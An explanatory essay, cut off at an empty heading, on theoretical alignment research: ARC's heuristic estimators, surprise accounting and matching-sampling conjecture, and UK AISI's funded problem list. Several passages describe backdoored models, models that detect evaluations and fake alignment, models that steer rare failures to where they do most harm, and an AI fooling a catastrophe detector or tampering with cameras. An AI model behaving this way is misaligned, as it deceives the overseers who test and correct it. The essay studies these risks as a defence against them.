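# Theoretical Research Agendas for Understanding Neural Networks in the Service of AI Alignment

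## What the agendas are for and how their questions are chosen

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what its developers and users intend. Most people who work on it run experiments in which they train a model, look for bad behaviour and adjust the training. A smaller group works from theory, posing precise mathematical questions about neural networks, the kind of program behind almost all current AI. They begin with questions simple enough to solve and hope to work up to methods that could check or train the largest systems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has the most explicit programme of this sort. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions ARC's reputation for unusually abstract work, even among AI safety groups.

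### Networks, training and averages

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind, and the one that much of the theory deals with, is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies the input by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by another matrix, and so on. With $L$ hidden layers it computes

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi(W^{(1)}x) \cdots\big).$$

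The entries of the matrices $W$ are the network's weights, and $\theta$ stands for all of them together. A common choice for the function $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of a layer is a neuron, its value for a particular input is its activation, and the number of neurons in a layer is the network's width. Language models have a more elaborate design but also consist of weights and fixed functions.

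A training program, rather than a person, sets a neural network's weights. It starts from random weights and a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is bad. The program runs the network on a small batch of examples, averages the loss, and uses calculus to find a small change to every weight that would lower that average. It makes the change and repeats the process, millions of times for a large model. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. The developers end up with a network that does well on the examples, and they can read every weight, but they have no account of why it works. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives an example using simple mathematics problems. He can generate the problems and find that the language model GPT-5.6 solves most of them, but his only way to predict the success rate is to run the model and count.

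Developers train a network to lower its expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible inputs, weighted by how likely each one is. They can't run the network on every input, so they estimate this average by sampling, also called Monte Carlo. They draw $N$ inputs at random, run the network on each and average the losses. The mean squared error of the estimate (the average squared difference from the true value) is the variance of the loss on a single random input divided by $N$, so cutting the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

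### What running the model can miss

Sampling works well for typical behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a tester who tries 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Training has the same problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ARC, points out that stochastic gradient descent may never draw a very rare and very harmful event, in which case the finished model takes no account of it.

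More samples would eventually fix this if the test inputs resembled the inputs the model receives in use, but they often don't. *Learning Theory*, part of a list of research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), points out that infinitely many functions agree on a training set and differ elsewhere. Which of those functions a network ends up computing depends on the training algorithm, the architecture and other design choices, and no theory yet predicts the result. An extreme case is a backdoor, a modification that makes a system behave differently on a particular trigger input. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* says that it may be impossible to detect a backdoor before the trigger arrives.

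A model can also behave well because the input looks like a test. Christiano argues that current systems already recognise when someone is evaluating them, and that a model whose only aim was wide deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Further training on its observed behaviour would then reinforce that aim as well as the good behaviour. Such a model also weakens the guarantees of learning theory, which typically cover all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases and treat the failures as randomly scattered. The alignment team at UK AISI notes in its research agenda that a sufficiently advanced model might control where the failures fall. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the one error could then come where it does the most damage.

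### From a safety problem to a question someone can work on

What theory can add is a chain of reductions that starts at a worry like these and ends at a problem with a definite answer. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) lays one out. Call the model $M$, and build a second system $C$, a "catastrophe detector", that looks at an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. Then search for a distribution $D$ of inputs that makes catastrophes as frequent as possible, and at the same time train $M$ to make them as rare as possible. Both halves of the procedure need the same number,

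$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,],$$

the probability that an input from $D$ leads to catastrophe. The vague problem of a model that might do something terrible has become the problem of estimating an expectation, and sampling is far too slow at this one when catastrophes are rare.

ARC gives a deliberately simple example of how one might do better. Suppose that $C$ returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that an analysis of $M$, $C$ and $D$ shows the conditions to be independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability that $C$ returns 1 is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs in total. Real networks will not divide so neatly into independent conditions, but the example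 shows that knowledge of a network's internal structure can replace an enormous number of tests.

ARC admits that the chain has a weak link. A model smarter than its detector could learn to fool it, and a perfect estimate of $C$'s verdicts would not help with that. Whether the whole chain would hold in practice is a question about safety rather than mathematics. The chain is still a useful way to choose research questions, because its last step, estimating an average from a network's structure, can be studied without any opinion about AI risk.

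Other chains end in other branches of mathematics. One in UK AISI's list starts with the problem of backdoors and ends with a problem that complexity theorists can work on now. The task is to find a natural family of functions that a defender can efficiently protect against backdoors, even though no efficient algorithm can learn the family from examples.

### Proposing and refuting

ARC's early questions were less precise than these. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes ARC's original method, which alternates between thinking of a training algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and thinking of a plausible story in which that algorithm fails badly. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm, even if the story is unlikely, as long as it is consistent with what is known about the world.

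His first example is an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, then picks the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. In the failure story, the AI's model of the world is better than the raters', and some plans tamper with the cameras in ways no rater could notice. He rejects the algorithm because a faked video can look better than any real future. He then considers a scheme in which AI assistants help the raters. It fails in a story where the AI's model of the world came out of a training search too large to divide into pieces that assistants could handle.

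In the third example, the refuter has to revise the counter-story. The proposal is to search only for models of the world that a person can understand. Christiano's counter-story has an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. This is inconsistent, because the AI would have to simulate the computer it runs on. He then weakens the story to an AI whose concepts are simpler than human ones, or alien to people, finds that the difficulty remains, and goes back to looking for a better algorithm.

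ARC says its method lets researchers reject most algorithms on paper without building them, and so get through many ideas quickly, but that they may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in real machine-learning models. Critics similarly question why stories about networks that simulate atoms should count, since real networks do not learn to do this. Christiano answers that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble these simple kinds of reasoning, and that he knows of no alignment scheme that works because a model is messy. This seems to justify rejecting an algorithm that fails on simple reasoning, but it does not show that an algorithm that survives the simple cases is safe. Christiano doesn't claim that it does; he expects, at best, convincing arguments and some years of failing to find a failure story.

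Another problem is that "plausible" has no definition. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked in the comments how compelling a story must be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He compares this to early cryptography, where people told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret before anyone defined security.

ARC tested the method most fully in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report on how to make a model honestly report what it knows, for instance that someone has tampered with a sensor. In the report, a "builder" proposes training strategies and a "breaker" constructs counterexamples. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a public contest on the problem, that it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of so far. The exercise clarified the difficulties but produced no algorithm,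 and ARC could not tell whether it was getting closer to one. Its later turn to estimation gave it a way to tell whether it was making progress. In 2025, ARC described the new goal as more concrete than its earlier ones and more directly tied to applications.

### Starting from a case that can be solved

A precise question may still be much too hard, and mathematicians usually respond by simplifying it until they can make progress. ARC first studied rare outputs in small transformer language models, the design behind current chatbots. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that a method inspired by ARC's theory beat naive sampling on these models but did worse than a direct search for inputs that trigger them. The team then moved to simpler networks, according to the summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*.

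The networks it chose are random MLPs, whose weights come from a bell curve and have had no training. Wu and colleagues pose the problem in one line: given the weights $\theta$, estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\,[M_\theta(X)],$$

the network's average output when every input coordinate is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The randomness can mislead. The task is to take the weights of one particular network and say what that network does on average, whereas most earlier theory fixed the input and averaged over all the networks one might have drawn. An answer of that older kind would be useless for checking a given model.

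ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies random networks, although they do nothing useful, because they are the simplest networks and every trained network started as one. ARC likens its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case, or part of it, and each step of training as the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder. Wide networks are also easier to approximate. Each neuron in a wide layer adds up many small contributions, so its activation roughly follows a bell curve, and the errors of suitable approximations shrink as the width grows.

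Some other theorists simplify by letting the network's width go to infinity, where they can derive exact formulas. Others keep the training but use a smaller network or a simpler task. UK AISI, for example, asks for the simplest toy settings in which a network's most probable way of generalising is harmful.

Simplified cases are more useful for ruling out ideas than for confirming them. If nobody can estimate the average output of a random network, there is little hope of doing so for a trained one. But a method that works on random networks may still fail on trained ones, because training adds the structure that matters.

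### Problem lists

Published lists help researchers outside the field find these questions. The largest recent effort is the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and philanthropies. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the fund's problem list groups questions by academic discipline and orders them roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The grouping lets an economist or a complexity theorist go straight to the relevant part. A typical entry has a summary, a paragraph on why the problem matters for safety, specific subproblems and a reading list. UK AISI says it favoured areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate.

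Some entries are broad enough to occupy a researcher for a whole career, while others are quite specific. One specific question is whether local learning coefficients, which measure how degenerate the loss is around a given set of weights, can predict when a model's capabilities or honesty will change abruptly during training. Another entry includes the problem of proving the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a formal version of the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. It also includes the problem of finding new methods to estimate rare probabilities, for which even an algorithm far too slow to use would be welcome.

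The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Of these, 101 reached the full application stage and 60 won grants. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Applications have since closed, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

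The fund gave ARC money for the 2026 paper on random MLPs. This is an endorsement, but not a wholly independent one, because the list's entry on heuristic arguments takes the no-coincidence conjecture from ARC's work, cites ARC's intuition about methods that avoid sampling, and refers readers to ARC's publications.

### Judging an agenda

UK AISI assessed proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. Those criteria suit a grant. For a research programme that may run for years before anyone can use its results, four questions matter more: whether its central question is precise, whether anyone can measure partial progress, whether a result could show the programme to be wrong, and whether an answer would bear on a system that people use.

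ARC's problems vary in how precisely they are defined. The random-MLP problem is fully specified, including the distribution of the weights. The broader conjecture behind it, that estimates deduced from a network's structure can always match sampling, is less precise because it depends on the word "mechanistic", for which ARC has no formal definition. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag inputs on which a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

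Progress on random networks is easy to measure because researchers can count the floating-point operations (FLOPs) a method performs and measure its error. ARC has turned this into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

A single failed estimate would not refute the general claim, because Winer holds that some further argument exists that would explain the failure and repair the estimate. Only a behaviour that provably has no explanation would refute it. The practical programme is easier to refute. Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano calls the programme a falsifiable bet and thinks that, if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

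ARC is furthest behind on relevance to real systems, and says it is a long way from applying any of this to a frontier model. Work outside theory has this problem too. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks how anyone could argue that a lie detector that works on current models will work on future ones. But the problem is worse for theorists, because the simplifications that make a question precise also make it less relevant to the systems people worry about.

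*Theory*, an online catalogue of theoretical work in AI safety, lists nine agendas, many of them about idealised agents or oversight schemes. The main lines of work on neural networks themselves are these:

- ARC and its collaborators look for formal explanations of a network, which an algorithm could use to predict its behaviour from its weights.
- Researchers in singular learning theory study the geometry of the loss, to learn which solutions training favours and when a network moves from one to another.
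- Theorists of representation ask what concepts a network forms internally, and whether those concepts match the ones that people or other networks use.
- A fourth group tries to prove statements about what a particular trained network does, accepting weaker conclusions in exchange for certainty.

One objection to all of these agendas is that short-term empirical work should come first, because powerful AI may arrive before theory produces anything useful.

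## Heuristic arguments as formal explanations of a network

When mathematicians can't prove something, they often still work out what the answer ought to be by treating certain quantities as if they were independent. ARC's agenda grew out of this habit. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed formalizing it in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, much as logicians once reduced proof to rules that a computer can check. They wanted to apply the result to neural networks, where they expected formal proof to be impossible.

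### Guessing by independence

Someone who needs $\mathbb{E}[XY]$, the average of a product, and knows nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related should guess $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. Christiano and colleagues don't present this rule as new, and the mathematician Terence Tao stated nearly the same rule in 2012, but no one had yet stated it precisely enough for a program to apply.

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, make a good example. Suppose we want to know how many pairs start below $N$ = 1,000,000. Roughly one number in $\ln N$ up to $N$ is prime, which here means one in 13.8. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, the expected count is

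$$\frac{N}{\ln^2 N} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{190.9} \approx 5{,}239.$$

But the two events are related. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by three lowers the estimate, because the chance that three divides neither number is 1/3, rather than the 4/9 that independence would give. Together with smaller corrections for 5, 7 and so on, this multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, to 6,917. The calculation also assumed a constant density of primes, although primes are more common among smaller numbers. Allowing for that gives about 8,248, compared with a true count of 8,169.

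Sometimes a new argument completely overturns the estimate. The same rule predicts thousands of prime pairs $x$ and $x+1$ below a million, but noticing that one of any two consecutive numbers is even overturns that prediction. The probabilities in the calculation cover only uncertainty due to chance, which Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish from the possibility that everyone has missed a correlation.

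Fermat's last theorem, which concerns whole-number solutions of $a^n + b^n = c^n$, shows both. For $n = 4$, assuming independence gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists, and successive corrections change this to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. For $n = 3$, the same assumption gives a probability of 1, but there are no solutions. The events are strongly dependent, because an algebraic identity generates every large solution from a smaller one. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.

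It is hard to say how often such arguments work. After sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments and had no formal standard for rejecting bad ones. Mathematicians do recognise this kind of statement, though. ARC's Jacob Hilton points to John Conway's word "probvious", which describes a statement with a convincing heuristic argument.

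### A program that accepts arguments

A heuristic estimator is a program that would do this kind of reasoning for any quantity. It takes a formal expression $Y$ and a list of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$, and returns a best guess, $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi_1, \dots, \pi_m)$. A person or another program has to supply the arguments, as with a proof checker. Unlike a proof checker, it returns an answer even when it has no arguments, and it must be able to combine several, since any one of them may need correcting.

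Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, as a test case. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random. Their small example has three inputs, and a circuit with the same behaviour is

$$C = \big[(z_1 \vee z_2) \wedge (z_1 \oplus z_3)\big] \oplus \big[(z_2 \vee z_3) \wedge (z_1 \oplus z_3)\big],$$

where $\vee$ means OR, $\wedge$ means AND, and $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 when its two inputs differ. On random bits an OR gives 1 with probability 3/4 and an XOR with probability 1/2, so if everything is independent each square bracket equals 1 with probability 3/8. The output is 1 when exactly one bracket is, which gives an estimate of $2 \times \frac{3}{8} \times \frac{5}{8} = \frac{30}{64}$, or about 0.47. The true figure is $\frac{2}{8}$, or 0.25, because only the inputs 100 and 001 produce a 1.

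An argument can use the fact that both brackets share the term $z_1 \oplus z_3$. When this term is 0, the output is 0. When it is 1, which happens half the time, the output is 1 if exactly one of the two ORs is 1. If we still treat the ORs as independent, the estimate becomes $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{3}{16}$, or about 0.19, which is closer but now too low. A further argument can use the fact that when $z_1$ and $z_3$ differ, one OR is certain to be 1 and the other depends only on $z_2$. This gives the right answer, $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$.

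A neural network is a much larger circuit of roughly this kind that does arithmetic on real numbers instead of logic on bits. The arguments now specify which correlations between activations to track. The simplest estimators compute the means and covariances of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer.

Running the circuit on random inputs would also have given about 0.25. Christiano and colleagues concede that 1,000 runs that all output 1 are more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion. They object that the runs don't show why the result holds, and that testing a deliberately scrambled version of the circuit would give the same estimate. They want deductive estimates, which follow from the circuit's structure.

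Sampling and deductive estimation treat a sum of $2^{256}$ terms differently when someone computes 1,000 random terms and finds that each equals 7. Sampling puts the total near $7 \times 2^{256}$. A deductive estimator corrects its estimates for those 1,000 terms but does not change the others without a further reason. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot define this distinction formally. Prohibiting randomness would not be enough, because a tester could choose the terms with a fixed, random-looking formula and learn no more about why they equal 7.

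### Why a proof asks too much

ARC explains its objection to proofs in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). A proof about a network has to allow for every possible interaction between its parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for each term. In a large network, this makes the final bound too loose to be useful. A heuristic argument assumes that the unexamined interactions are unstructured and makes a best guess.

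Christiano and colleagues give the example of fifteen billiard balls that start at random places on the left half of a frictionless table, each moving at a metre per second in a random direction. The problem is to find the chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds. An exact answer needs a probability distribution over 60 numbers, two for position and two for velocity for each ball. If we assume the balls are independent, a distribution over four numbers is enough, and the answer comes out extremely close to 50%. The same calculation would work for $10^{20}$ gas molecules. A proof would have to rule out every organised pattern of motion that might keep the balls on one side. They point out that for large, complicated systems, this effectively includes proving that the particles are unlikely to develop into living things.

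Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument does not guarantee its conclusion. ARC compared the two approaches on a small transformer trained to find the largest number in a list, for which other researchers had already proved lower bounds on accuracy. The heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. This is encouraging, but the comparison is not quite fair, because a lower bound is meant to be below the true value and must be certain to hold.

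An estimator that assumes no structure by default would miss any structure that nobody has pointed out. This is a concern for safety because that structure could be a backdoor. ARC proposes to search thoroughly for structure and to build the explanation while the network is training, so that it accounts for whatever structure training creates.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, already reason this way informally. For example, they might explain why a neuron detects curves in images by pointing to its connections to an earlier curve-detecting neuron. A third neuron could be cancelling the earlier neuron's signal, but they assume that none is unless someone finds one.

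Unlike them, ARC does not require that a person understand the result. Its *Research update* (2024) argues that most interpretability methods can work only where people can grasp the network's concepts, and that current methods also depend on strong assumptions about how networks store information. One common assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A heuristic argument is a formal object, like a computer-checked proof. A person could check each step without understanding the whole, and the argument could describe mechanisms that have no short human explanation.

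This removes the usual test of an explanation, which is whether it makes sense to the reader. A program that searches for explanations needs a numerical score for how good each one is.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC proposes calculating this number by surprise accounting. An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. An explanation's score, where lower is better, is the surprise that remains in the behaviour once the explanation is known, plus the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the number of things in it that just happened to work out.

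ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight input bits that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Its top and bottom halves have the same shape and take the same inputs, and a final gate combines them. With no explanation, each output is treated as a fair coin flip, so the 256 outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR of random inputs is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the surprise of the outputs falls to $256 \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits.

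| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

On its own, noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely reduces the total surprise. Combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that the bottom half computes the exact negation of the top half, and the OR of any statement and its negation is always TRUE. ARC built the circuit by drawing the top half at random and then copying and negating it, so there is no further pattern to find. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect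 a better explanation.

Checking all 256 inputs one by one proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but by this score it explains nothing, because each check is a separate coincidence and the surprise only moves from the behaviour into the explanation. If a network has simply memorised a list of facts, a lookup table counts as a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total.

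But the totals depend on the initial assumptions. The OR gate adds one bit of surprise only because ARC assumed that ANDs and ORs were equally likely. If ARC had assumed that nine in ten gates were ORs, it would have added 0.15 bits. It is unclear what the corresponding assumption should be for a trained language model. ARC itself called surprise accounting an informal framework "with many missing details".

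### What a good estimator would have to satisfy

A score for explanations is of little use without an estimator that can read them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu tried to pin one down by listing properties that any reasonable estimator should have:

- It returns $c$ when asked for the constant $c$.
- Its estimates are linear, so that its estimate of $X + Y$ is its estimate of $X$ plus its estimate of $Y$.
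- It respects proofs: given a proof that $X \geq 0$, it never returns a negative number for $X$.
- Irrelevant arguments leave its estimates unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- It treats quantities as independent when no argument connects them.

The requirements on irrelevance and independence are only informal, but they still rule out a lot. For example, they rule out an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. If $A$ and $B$ are two complicated quantities, each equal to 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them, this estimator gives 1/2 for $AB$, where 1/4 would be sensible. It also gives 1/2 for $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$, so its four estimates add up to 2, although the four products always add up to 1.

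The best candidate in the 2022 paper tracks only the correlations it is advised to track. It sometimes returns probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, or a negative average for a squared number, so it fails to respect proofs. Neyman's doctoral thesis (2024) presents an algorithm for Boolean circuits that is both linear and respectful of proofs. It lists all the constraints that those two properties impose and solves them together. But adding an argument that contains no information can change its estimates.

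One natural requirement, that every valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, is deliberately left off the list. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ each equal $+1$ or $-1$, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ should raise the estimate to 1. But if $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so a valid argument has moved the estimate further from the truth. Anyone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this, for instance by computing all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones.

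### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for a further property that might narrow the field. They took it from probability theory. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today, so a rational estimate of one's own future estimate equals the current one. For a heuristic estimator the corresponding rule is

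$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi'),$$

where $\Pi'$ is part of a larger set of arguments $\Pi$. In their example $Y$ is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no arguments each digit averages 4.5, and the estimate is 90. A computation showing that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. The rule requires that, at this point, the estimate of what the estimate will be after the second digit is also 90.5. (The second digit is 4, which brings it back to 90; the true sum is 78.)

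This rule seems right but gives little help in finding an estimator. A programmer could satisfy it by adding a special case for questions about the estimator's own output. Even the simplest equation that follows from the rule contains the estimator's own code, so it doesn't show how the estimator should answer simple questions.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a replacement they call accuracy. Over some distribution of similar problems, the estimator's errors should average to zero and be uncorrelated with the simple estimates it was given to combine. Accuracy is easy to state, but it failed in two ordinary settings.

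The first was the average product of several normally distributed variables. It equals a sum over all the ways of pairing the variables, and 20 variables already have more than 650 million pairings. A natural argument computes the total for some large family of pairings. Combining two such arguments exactly by a weighted sum requires counting the pairings their families share. This is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. Sampling can approximate the count, but the running time can become exponential when the two families nearly coincide.

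The other was the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated by choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying them, and adding up the products over all possible choices. Independence assumptions yield three quick estimates, from the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. Combining them with linear regression is accurate, but it can give a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries. For example, if a 3×3 matrix has a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both zero, but the whole-matrix estimate is slightly positive and the regression gives it a negative weight, so the combined estimate is negative. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate avoids negative answers and has a sensible justification, but it isn't accurate. Christiano and colleagues knew of no natural way to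 combine the estimates accurately while avoiding negative answers.

They also disliked having to choose a distribution of problems, because a best guess about one quantity shouldn't depend on which other quantities someone might have asked about. They eventually rejected accuracy and wrote that they had no satisfactory replacement. Linearity and respect for proofs are too weak, since a strange estimator can satisfy both, and every attempt at a stronger property was either unusable or in conflict with common sense. Nobody has been able to say exactly what a good general estimator would be, or has shown that one is impossible.

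### Looking for a measure of success

This left ARC without a good way to tell whether it was making progress. The 2022 paper had proposed collecting informal arguments whose conclusions experts would be very surprised to see revised, then testing whether an estimator reaches those conclusions and keeps them no matter what misleading arguments someone adds. A program could pass this test by storing the answers, so some examples would have to stay secret, and "misleading" had no definition beyond the experts' surprise. The desired properties did not help much either, because an estimator either has a property or lacks it, and the list gives no way to judge whether an estimator that fails on irrelevant arguments is closer to the goal than one that returns negative probabilities.

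By the end of the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues had turned to explanations expressed as a probability distribution over a network's activations. They still lacked a family of distributions rich enough to describe arbitrary behaviour, and a measure of an explanation's quality, which here would be a loss function whose minimum is a good explanation.

In 2025 ARC adopted a new aim, which it calls the matching sampling principle. An estimator must predict a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Researchers can check this without first agreeing about surprise or coherence. The aim is also narrower, because each network architecture can have its own estimator instead of one that works for all of mathematics. One problem from 2022 remains. The estimator must still be deductive, a loosely defined requirement, because otherwise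 an algorithm could match sampling simply by sampling.

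## The aim of matching random sampling

The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that ARC needed two attempts to state. The first is flawed but easier to follow.

### The first statement

An architecture $M$ is the design of a network without its weights. With weights $\theta$, it computes a function $M_\theta$ that takes $n$ random bits and returns a number. $M$ can include a generator that turns the bits into realistic inputs, so the setup is not limited to networks that take random bits directly. It can also include the catastrophe detector that judges the output. The quantity to estimate is the average output, $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.

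According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and all weights $\theta$ have an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most a constant multiple of theirs. For every error tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimate $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon)$ then meets three conditions:

- Computing it takes time $O(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$, about as long as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
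- Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$, which is the mean squared error of an average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs.
- The estimator is mechanistic.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest. The estimator then has time for 10,000 runs. The variance is 1/4, so the estimate may be off by at most 0.005.

A single estimator must work for every network of the same design. The explanation can depend on the network's weights, but the same explanation must work for every tolerance. According to a comment from ARC on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, its researchers used to imagine one estimator that reads an argument, and now imagine a family of estimators, one for each computing budget.

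ARC limits the explanation's length because it wants to build the explanation alongside the weights, and updating the explanation should take no more computation than updating the weights. ARC also thinks this length is enough, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its own size.

### An explanation that contains the answer

The flaw is that $\pi$ could simply be the number $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$, which the estimator would then output. Such a $\pi$ would be short and give a perfectly accurate estimate without explaining anything.

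ARC's repair relies on the idea that anyone who understands a network can answer many questions about it. It divides the input into a context $c$ and remaining bits $x$, and asks for the average over $x$ for a given $c$. Someone has to fix the explanation before drawing $c$ at random. The condition on the error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

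For example, $c$ could encode a user's request, and $x$ the random choices that a language model makes while answering it. An explanation that listed the answer for every context would be far too long, since even a 100-bit context has about $10^{30}$ possible values.

The estimator needs to be accurate only on average over contexts. Requiring accuracy on every context would be too strict, because a network might run $c$ as a program, and an explanation written before anyone chose $c$ could not help with the worst such program. An estimator can therefore satisfy the principle and still be badly wrong on a small fraction of contexts.

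The principle also has variants. One removes $\varepsilon$ by replacing the network with a larger one that runs the original on $m$ inputs and averages the results. The average has $1/m$ of the original variance, so matching one run of the larger network amounts to matching $m$ runs of the original, provided one estimator works for every $m$. In a more ambitious variant, the architecture is a universal computer and $\theta$ is a program with limited running time. Solving this case would solve every architecture, because one can rewrite any network as a program only slightly longer than its weights. The average-case version, which ARC's Winer set out in 2026, requires only that the estimator match sampling on random instances of an architecture. All the cases ARC has solved so far are average-case.

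### Building the explanation during training

Knowing that a good explanation exists is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$, which fixes the starting weights and the choice of training examples, into weights $T(s)$. Under this version of the principle, every $T$ has a matching explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation $E(s)$ in at most a constant multiple of the time $T$ takes. The error condition is the same as before, with $T(s)$ in place of $\theta$ and $E(s)$ in place of $\pi$, except that both sides are now averages over seeds as well as contexts.

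Because it has the seed, $E$ can follow every step of training and record structure as it forms. If this took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small increase in exchange for avoiding catastrophe. If both algorithms have unlimited time, this version becomes equivalent to the previous one, because $T$ can search for the worst possible weights and $E$ for the most helpful explanation. ARC has not proved that a suitable $E$ always exists.

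These versions don't require the estimator to check the explanation. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An explaining algorithm that followed the process could report this luck but not prove it briefly. ARC accepts unverified explanations because the error bound already covers whatever $E$ produces. A version with verification would have to give the estimator more time, by a factor of the length of $\theta$, and ARC doubts that this would be feasible in practice.

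### What counts as mechanistic

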